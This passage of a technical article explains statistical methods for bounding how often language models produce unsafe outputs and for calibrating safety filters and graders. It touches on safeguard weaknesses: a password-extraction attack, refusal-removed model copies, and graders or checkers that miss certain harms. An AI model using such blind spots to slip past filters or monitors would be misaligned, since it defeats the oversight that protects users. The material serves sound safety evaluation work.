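A Bayesian calculation gives a probability for the particular model that passed the test. It requires a prior, a distribution that describes the developer's beliefs about the failure rate *r* before testing. Under a uniform prior (all rates equally likely, as in the earlier Bayesian interval), the probability density of *r* after *n* safe outputs is (*n* + 1)(1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a known *r*, the next *m* outputs would all be safe with probability (1 − *r*)ᵐ, and averaging this over the density gives

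P(next *m* all safe) = ∫₀¹ (1 − *r*)ᵐ (*n* + 1)(1 − *r*)ⁿ d*r* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After 10,000 safe outputs, the next 526 have a 95% chance of all being safe, in line with the 19-to-1 rule. The chance falls to 50% for the next 10,000 and to about 1% for the next million.

These answers depend on the prior. A uniform prior implies that, before the test, the developer expected half of all outputs to be unsafe and saw only a 0.1% chance of a failure rate below 0.1%. That is far too pessimistic for a model trained to be safe. But a more optimistic prior can determine the result almost by itself. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for a more flexible family of priors. They worked in hours of operation, but for rare failures their formula applies equally well to outputs:

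P(next *m* all safe) ≈ [(*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*)]ᵃ.

The number *b* acts like extra clean tests that the developer counts before testing the model, and a small *a* puts most of the belief on very low failure rates. If *b* is negligible and *m* equals *n*, the same test results give a probability of 50% for *a* = 1, 71% for *a* = 0.5 and 93% for *a* = 0.1.

In one of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and an engineer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another million hours. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the program already had a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, and the 1,000 failure-free hours raised that to only 50%.

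An assessor who doesn't want to commit to a full prior can use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only probabilities for a few ranges of the failure rate and then uses the least favorable prior that fits them. Salako and Muhammad (2025) compared this method with the uniform prior in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. To conclude that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly, an assessor with the uniform prior needs 4,602 clean tests. An assessor who adopts that prior's probabilities for only three ranges, and assumes the worst within each, can need 46,861. For some choices of ranges, a single failure makes the conclusion impossible to reach, however many clean tests follow.

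### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Pass-or-fail counts discard information that a developer may have. A prompt that yields an unsafe output once in a thousand tries is more worrying than one that yields it once in a billion, although both would probably pass a single try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these per-prompt failure probabilities to predict how bad the riskiest prompt will be in a much larger deployment:

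1. Measure the failure probability *p* of each prompt in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

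Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives conditions under which the line is approximately straight. If it is straight, the logarithm of *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 0.1% of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold step, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000.

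Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. To avoid sampling enormous numbers of outputs, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings where they forecast the riskiest prompt, however, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

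A specific answer is only a proxy for harm, because a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the riskiest prompt would fail more than half the time.

The method's estimate depends on a model of the tail, so it is not a guaranteed bound. Two populations of prompts can have the same failure probabilities up to the 99.9% quantile and differ completely above it, and a test of a few hundred prompts would rarely reveal the difference. The forecasts also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would cover six.

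### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Angell and colleagues estimate the failure probability of a single prompt by *importance sampling*, a standard technique for rare events. They build an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations toward harmful answers, sample outputs from that version, and have a grader mark them. Each unsafe output then counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to write it:

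estimate = (1/*k*) Σ [P(output *i* from the original) / P(output *i* from the unsafe version)] × *h*ᵢ,

where *k* is the number of outputs and *h*ᵢ is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one. Suppose 100 of 500 outputs are unsafe, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is (100/500)/2,000 = 0.01%. A developer who drew 500 outputs from the original model would see no failures 95% of the time.

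A preliminary experiment shows why such a method is needed. Angell and colleagues had five small models answer 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 tries, it did so at least once for 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Grading errors may again explain some of the increase, since one false alarm per 10,000 safe outputs would flag 63% of requests that a model always answered safely.

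The importance-sampling estimates generally agreed with the failure rates from 10,000 ordinary outputs and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out prompts with no failures in the 10,000 outputs, so it does not test the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

The estimate is unbiased (correct on average over repeated samples), but it is not an upper bound. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original produces, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally such an answer will appear with an enormous weight, which keeps the average correct. Because the estimate is never negative, it can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so one-twentieth of it is a valid 95% lower bound. An upper bound would require a limit on how large the weights can be.

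A precise failure estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to how often the model fails when the same request is reworded. Phi-4's estimated failure probability on a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was below one in a million, but it was 19% for one of 25 ordinary rewordings. Angell and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities for 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst failure probability among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of the same 309 requests in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting failures on unfamiliar requests.

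A developer can also blend an unsafe version with the original in varying proportions. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), do this with Qwen 3 4B and a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. At each word, they blend the two models' scores for the possible next words, using a weight *α* that runs from 0 (only the unsafe copy) to 1 (only the original). They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of *α* where compliance is common enough to observe. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as *α* rises, so they extend the line to *α* = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

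If the blend complies 10% of the time at *α* = 0.7 and 1% at *α* = 0.8, the line gives a forecast of 0.01% for the original model. This forecast is sensitive to small counts. With 100 outputs at each point, 1% is a single failure, and a second failure at *α* = 0.8 would raise the forecast from 0.01% to 0.08%. More points reduce this sensitivity but do not remove it.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on requests that Qwen had refused 100 times. The method was as good at predicting which of these Qwen would answer within 100,000 tries as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many outputs. This test measures only how well the method ranks prompts, so the result would be the same if every forecast were a hundred times too low. The method therefore gives another model-dependent estimate, and Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold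 elsewhere.

### A guaranteed bound for one prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtain a mathematically guaranteed bound, but only a lower one, on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its possible responses form a tree, and the probability of each response is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. The method searches for branches that are likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. This total needs no confidence level, because any harmful branches the search missed could only increase it, so it cannot exceed the true failure probability.

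In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a response counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response was about 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced no harmful responses, and its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval had an upper limit of 5.2%. The true probability could lie anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

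A lower bound can refute a claim that a model never answers a certain request, or does so less than once in a billion tries, but it can't support a claim of safety. The search could give a useful upper bound only if it accounted for nearly all of the model's possible safe responses, and there are far too many. To get an upper bound without making assumptions about the tail, the developer still has to count failures in ordinary outputs.

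### The argument from reliability engineering

Engineers faced a similar problem with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

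Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first bug was removed and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and they would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could support claims that testing can't. If a development method has succeeded on all of its first five projects, its chance of succeeding on the sixth is only 6/7, or 86%, under a uniform prior. Redundancy helps less than it would if failures were independent, because separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A developer that multiplies a model's failure rate of 0.1% by a filter's miss rate of 0.1% to get one in a million ignores the possibility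 that both fail on the same inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would justify somewhat stronger claims, but not failure rates several orders of magnitude lower than testing can show.

Language models can be tested faster than aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month could meet their standard after 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. A language-model developer can likewise generate many outputs in parallel. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion outputs without a failure, roughly as many as worldwide use produces in a few days.

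In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their review of the debate after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that cheaper computing has made much larger tests possible. They reject the fixed limits others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. But they point out that in very large tests, the main doubt becomes whether outputs are judged correctly. For a language model, a grader makes that judgment. Nobody could check the billions of outputs it passed, so if it never recognizes some kind of harm, that harm could be common without affecting the result.

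Some engineers responded by setting no numerical limit on software errors. The aviation software standard DO-178B prescribed good development practices instead, because the available ways of estimating errors were not trustworthy enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but says that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable system, and they prefer designs that don't need one. British nuclear guidelines, for example, never credited safety software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 and relied on separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

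Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a more constructive reply. Careful development may justify a high probability *p*₀ that software has no relevant faults at all. If faulty software fails with probability *q* on each use, then

P(no failure in *n* uses) = *p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as *n* grows. If *p*₀ is 99%, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long people use it.

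This argument is hard to apply to a language model, which gives some probability to almost any text. The positive lower bounds that Nazeri and colleagues found rule out a failure probability of zero on those prompts. Rushby and colleagues' second idea is easier to apply. Regulators could require enough evidence for an aircraft's first six months with a small fleet, rather than for its whole service life, and then use those months as evidence for a longer period with a larger fleet.

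Such a staged release limits the damage if the developer stops at the first failure, but it does not make a failure less likely. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 clean outputs and a uniform prior, and at each stage releases as many more outputs as have a 95% chance of all being safe. Each stage adds about 5% to the total, so reaching 10 million outputs takes about 135 stages. The chance of completing them all without a failure is 0.1%, the same as if the developer had released all 10 million at once.

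Evidence from an earlier setting can help at the start of a new stage. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a self-driving example in which an assessor starts out 80% confident that a reliability target is met. After 200 clean scenarios in a new setting, conservative confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the previous setting raises it to 89.9%, but more scenarios from that setting add little because the assessor's prior beliefs limit how high confidence can go.

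Staged release also depends on good records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether to override a vehicle's planned maneuver, and that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious, if the logs count failures without recording their type.

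Ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can also, in the worst case, make reliability claims dangerously optimistic, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence in the software can eventually fall as tests without failures accumulate, because a very long series of successes may reflect correlation between the tests instead of a low failure rate.

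## Can a filter be set so that a stated share of outputs is safe?

A developer can set a filter this way if future outputs come from the population it sampled and "safe" means marked safe by the grader. In the earlier sections, the developer tested a fixed system and then calculated what share of outputs it could claim were safe. It can also choose the share first and adjust the system until the data support the claim. Developers commonly do this by adding a filter that gives each output a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter.

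In the running example, 8 unsafe outputs in 10,000 supported a claim that 99.85% of outputs are safe, but not that 99.9% are. A filter that catches some of those 8 could raise the supported claim to 99.9%.

### Choosing the threshold

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, developed a procedure for systems that return a set of plausible answers, such as possible diagnoses for a brain scan. Applied to an output filter, it works as follows:

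1. Choose a target failure rate *α*, a confidence level 1 − *δ*, and a list of thresholds from strict to lenient.
2. Draw a calibration sample of random outputs that played no part in training the filter. Record the filter's score and the grader's mark for each one, without blocking anything.
3. At the strictest threshold, count the unsafe outputs that the filter would show, and compute an upper confidence bound on their rate.
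4. If the bound is below *α*, move to the next threshold and repeat.
5. Stop at the first threshold where the bound reaches *α*, and use the threshold before it.

Suppose the target is 0.1% at 95% confidence, the risk scores run from 0 to 1, and the 10,000 outputs give these results:

| Threshold | Unsafe outputs shown | 95% upper bound on their rate | Safe outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.047% | 900 |
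| 0.2 | 2 | 0.063% | 520 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.078% | 240 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.092% | 110 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.105% | 40 |

The scan stops at 0.8, so the developer sets the threshold to 0.6. If *R*(*λ*) is the true rate of unsafe outputs shown at threshold *λ*, and *λ̂* is the threshold chosen, the guarantee is

P(*R*(*λ̂*) ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the method fails only if the developer draws a bad calibration set, which happens with probability at most *δ*.

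The developer computes five bounds here, each with a 5% risk of error, but the total risk is still 5%. This is because the scan can end on a threshold that is too lenient only if it accepts the strictest threshold on the list whose true rate exceeds the target. It accepts that threshold only if the upper bound there falls below the target, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

The type of bound matters a lot when the target is small. When each output is marked safe or unsafe, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound, which the table uses. They also describe a simpler bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, that adds √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)) to the observed rate. With 10,000 outputs this adds 1.2 percentage points, so even a filter with no unsafe outputs in the sample could not be shown to meet a target of 0.1%. The simpler bound would need about 1.5 million outputs without a failure,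 compared with 2,995 for the exact one.

### Why the order of testing matters

The rates in the table are shares of all outputs, with blocked outputs counted as safe. Users may care more about the share of unsafe outputs among those they see. If a filter shows 100 of 10,000 outputs and 5 are unsafe, those 5 make up 0.05% of all outputs but 5% of what users see. In the running example the difference is small, because the filter shows 9,886 outputs at a threshold of 0.6. The upper bound for those outputs alone is 0.093%, which still meets the target.

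As a filter becomes more lenient, the share of all outputs that are both unsafe and shown can only rise. The unsafe share of shown outputs can also fall, if the more lenient threshold mainly adds safe ones. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to rates that can rise or fall by running a separate hypothesis test for each threshold. The developer must fix the order of the tests without looking at the calibration data and stop at the first failure, because continuing would give extra chances to pass by luck. Any fixed order is valid, but a scan that starts with the most lenient threshold would probably fail at once and certify nothing.

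A scan can also start at too strict a threshold. A threshold that shows fewer than 2,995 calibration outputs cannot meet a target of 0.1% for the outputs shown, even if all of them are safe. The developer can use the filter's scores to choose a starting threshold that shows enough outputs, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the safe-or-unsafe marks.

Some settings, such as the choice of system prompt, have no natural order. Suppose a developer tests 20 system prompts on 10,000 outputs each and accepts any prompt with 4 or fewer failures. If every prompt had a true failure rate just above 0.1%, each would pass about 2.9% of the time. At least one would pass in about 45% of such comparisons if the results were independent. The simplest remedy Angelopoulos and colleagues give is the Bonferroni correction, which divides *δ* among the settings as simultaneous bounds divide it among prompts.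 With 20 prompts, the developer would need 99.75% confidence for each and could accept only prompts with at most 1 failure in 10,000.

### Conformal prediction and its two guarantees

Conformal prediction also sets thresholds from a calibration sample, but its usual guarantee is weaker. Suppose a developer wants a filter to pass at least 95% of harmless outputs and has the filter's scores for 100 harmless outputs drawn at random. Conformal prediction sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. By the earlier argument about ranks, a new harmless output scores above the threshold with probability 5/101, or just under 5%.

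That probability is an average over calibration samples, but the developer has only one sample. If fewer than five of its 100 scores fall in the top 5% of the population, the threshold is too low and the filter passes fewer than 95% of harmless outputs. This happens in about 44% of samples. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the filter passes at least 95% of harmless outputs should use the second-largest score as the threshold, which is too low in only 3.7% of samples. The third-largest would be too low in 11.8%.

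*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) showed that the common version of conformal prediction, which sets aside a calibration sample, is a form of Wilks's method for tolerance intervals applied to the calibration scores. The same binomial formula therefore gives its confidence level for any content. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) showed that Bates and colleagues' procedure produces the same tolerance regions.

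Conformal risk control applies the average guarantee to failure rates. If the filter would show *K* unsafe outputs from a calibration sample of *n*, the method requires

(*K* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 10,000 outputs and a target of 0.1%, conformal risk control allows *K* to be as high as 9, whereas the procedure with 95% confidence allows only 4. The running example has only 8 unsafe outputs in total, so under conformal risk control the developer could leave the filter off. The confidence that at least 99.9% of outputs are safe would then be just 67%.

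Several recent methods for language models use the average guarantee. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses it to limit measures such as the rate of safety violations without access to the models' internal workings. *C-SafeGen* (2026) can calculate the risk for a given setting or find settings that achieve a chosen expected risk. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each proposed tap or swipe, and the system carries out only actions that score below a calibrated threshold.

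Feng and colleagues say that a setting of 1% ensures that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But their formula divides the number of harmful actions carried out by the number of all proposed actions, including those the system stopped. If the system carried out only half of the proposed actions, as many as 2% of the actions it carried out could be harmful.

Both kinds of guarantee also apply to the average over inputs, so error rates can differ between types of input. Vovk tested conformal prediction on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%, using 999 messages for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Over eight random splits of the data, the error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%, partly because the test sets were small. On average, it was 3.6% for legitimate email and 9.1% for spam. Calibrating separately for spam and legitimate email brought both rates to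 about 5%.

A developer could similarly calibrate a safety filter for each subject, but each would need its own sample. This approach cannot extend to every individual prompt because, as Colombo (2026) notes in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, no finite calibration sample can guarantee the target for every input without assumptions about the data. Colombo instead limits how many inputs can be far from the target, partly by the same reasoning that turned an average failure rate into a limit for 99% of prompts.

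### Tests on language models

In *Prompt Risk Control*, an early application, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) chose a system prompt instead of setting a filter. They wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of a chatbot's outputs had a toxicity score of 0.05 or lower. They tried 20 system prompts on 3,500 user queries, using Flan-T5-XXL to write the responses and an automated classifier to score them. On a separate test set, the prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded the toxicity limit, while the most helpful prompt that had met the 95% confidence requirement stayed within it.

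This is a tolerance statement with low content, since up to 7.5% of outputs may exceed the limit by any amount. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses that weakness by controlling the average severity of the worst outputs, such as the worst 10%. Its method generates several responses to a prompt and keeps only those whose machine-assigned toxicity score is below a threshold. It sets the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the worst outputs' average toxicity score from human raters stays below a target.

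Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 unfinished sentences, which Llama 2 7B completed 40 times each. They repeatedly split these prompts at random, using 60% for calibration and the rest for testing. The average severity in the tail met every target they set, from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human graders, and a deliberately biased version of it as the machine grader. The most efficient of the three versions of the method they tried relies on a normal approximation, so its guarantee holds only for large samples. The other two have guarantees for any sample size but set stricter thresholds.

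Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), replace the filter's score with votes. Several copies of a language model check each output, and if too few approve, the system generates a new one. They chose two prompts that often caused failures. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a math problem, and GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly in 62 of 100 trials. In the other, an attacker tried to get a password from GPT-3.5 Turbo and succeeded in 11 of 50.

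From these samples, Watts and Sokol predicted the failure rate with six checkers and at least four approvals, using two methods. They then ran the system until it had accepted 1,000 outputs for each prompt:

| Prompt | Failure rate without checkers | Predicted with checkers | Observed with checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problem | 62% | 15.5% or 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Password | 22% | 2.2% or 4.2% | 3.2% |

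The checkers greatly reduced failures, and the predictions were close. But the method chooses its settings from estimates without an upper confidence bound, so it does not give the guarantee above. From the 32 failures in 1,000 accepted password outputs, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95.7% of such outputs are safe, but only for that attack.

Watts and Sokol also extrapolate to a failure rate of one in a trillion, which would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked output for the math problem and 160 times as much for the password. To reach that rate, the checkers must approve some safe output more often than any unsafe one, and Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this. If 1% of outputs revealed the password in a way that every checker missed, a sample of 50 would contain none of these outputs 61% of the time, and adding checkers could not bring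 the failure rate below 1%.

A language model that answers only "allow" or "block" has no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead searches for a system prompt that keeps the share of missed attacks below a limit, with a stated confidence, while allowing as many harmless requests as possible. The limit applies only to attacks, so the number that get through depends on how common attacks are. A filter that misses 5% of attacks lets through 50 in every 100,000 requests if 1% of requests are attacks, but 500 if 10% are.

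Calibration can also apply to other quantities, such as the number of outputs until the first unsafe one, which Davidov and colleagues bounded.

### Blocked outputs

A developer can meet any target by blocking every output, so the usefulness of the guarantee depends on how many harmless outputs the filter blocks. At a threshold of 0.6 in the running example, the filter blocks 110 harmless outputs to catch 4 unsafe ones. At the same rate, it would block 11,000 harmless outputs in every million. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch one more unsafe output in the sample and block another 130 harmless ones.

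Even a perfect filter has to block some outputs if the model fails too often. If the failure rate without a filter is *μ*, and the filter blocks a share *b* of outputs, all of them unsafe, then the failure rate among shown outputs is (*μ* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). Keeping this at or below *α* requires

*b* ≥ (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*).

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this formula to check whether a target is practical before any calibration. On Anthropic's test of harmful requests, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 5.33% of the time without a system prompt. Reducing that rate to 0.1% would require blocking at least 5.2% of its outputs. A real filter would block more, because it would also block some harmless outputs by mistake.

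Kotte tested six open-weight models on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions, counting wrong answers as failures. At strict error targets, the basic bound certified a threshold in only 51 of 716 configurations, and the best of three bounds did so in 80. The models' error rates were often far above the targets. In one case, a model with a 24% error rate would have had to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet a 10% target.

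A better filter reduces these drawbacks. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the system needed fewer attempts to find an acceptable response when the machine's scores agreed more closely with the "human" ones. The guarantee does not require an accurate filter, because calibration measures how many unsafe outputs the filter lets through and sets a stricter threshold for a poor one.

### Dependence on the grader

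The guarantee depends on the grader, because the calibration counts only outputs the grader marks unsafe. If the grader catches 90% of unsafe outputs and raises no false alarms, the upper bound at a threshold of 0.6 rises from 0.092% to 0.102%, just above the target. The developer would have to lower the threshold to 0.4, where the corrected bound is 0.086%.

This correction assumes that the grader is equally good at every threshold, which may be too optimistic. The unsafe outputs that a filter lets through are mostly ones that look harmless, so the grader may miss them too. The problem is likely to be worse if the filter and grader are versions of the same language model. The developer should measure the grader's sensitivity on unsafe outputs that the filter lets through.

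### When traffic changes

A calibrated threshold can stop working when users send different prompts, as they often do after a release. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate was above the target. The error rate among the answers shown exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 cases.

If only the mix of prompts changes, the developer can reweight the calibration outputs to match the new mix. Zollo and colleagues tested this by calibrating on ordinary conversations and then moving to prompts written to provoke harmful answers. They had scores for 40,000 ordinary outputs but only the text of 38,961 hostile prompts. Without reweighting, the upper bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the actual value of 0.00083. The reweighted bound was valid, but at 0.01541 it was about 19 times the actual value. A bound on the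 median also doesn't limit how toxic the worst half of the outputs can be.

The developer has to estimate the weights, and errors in them can make the guarantee false. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows how to keep the stated confidence by using a range for each weight and assuming the least favorable values. Wider ranges require a stricter threshold. Even then, reweighting cannot correct for a new model that answers the same prompts differently.

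Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold as results come in. In Kotte's experiments, this reduced violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually over time. It failed on the same 14 of 16 transfers to a different dataset, however quickly the threshold moved. A monitor that used feedback on every answer, including the withheld ones, correctly certified none of the 16. The equivalent for a safety filter would be to keep grading a random sample of current outputs, drawn before the filter blocks any. To renew a claim of 99.9% at 95% confidence from new data alone, the developer would need to grade at least 2,995 new outputs each time.
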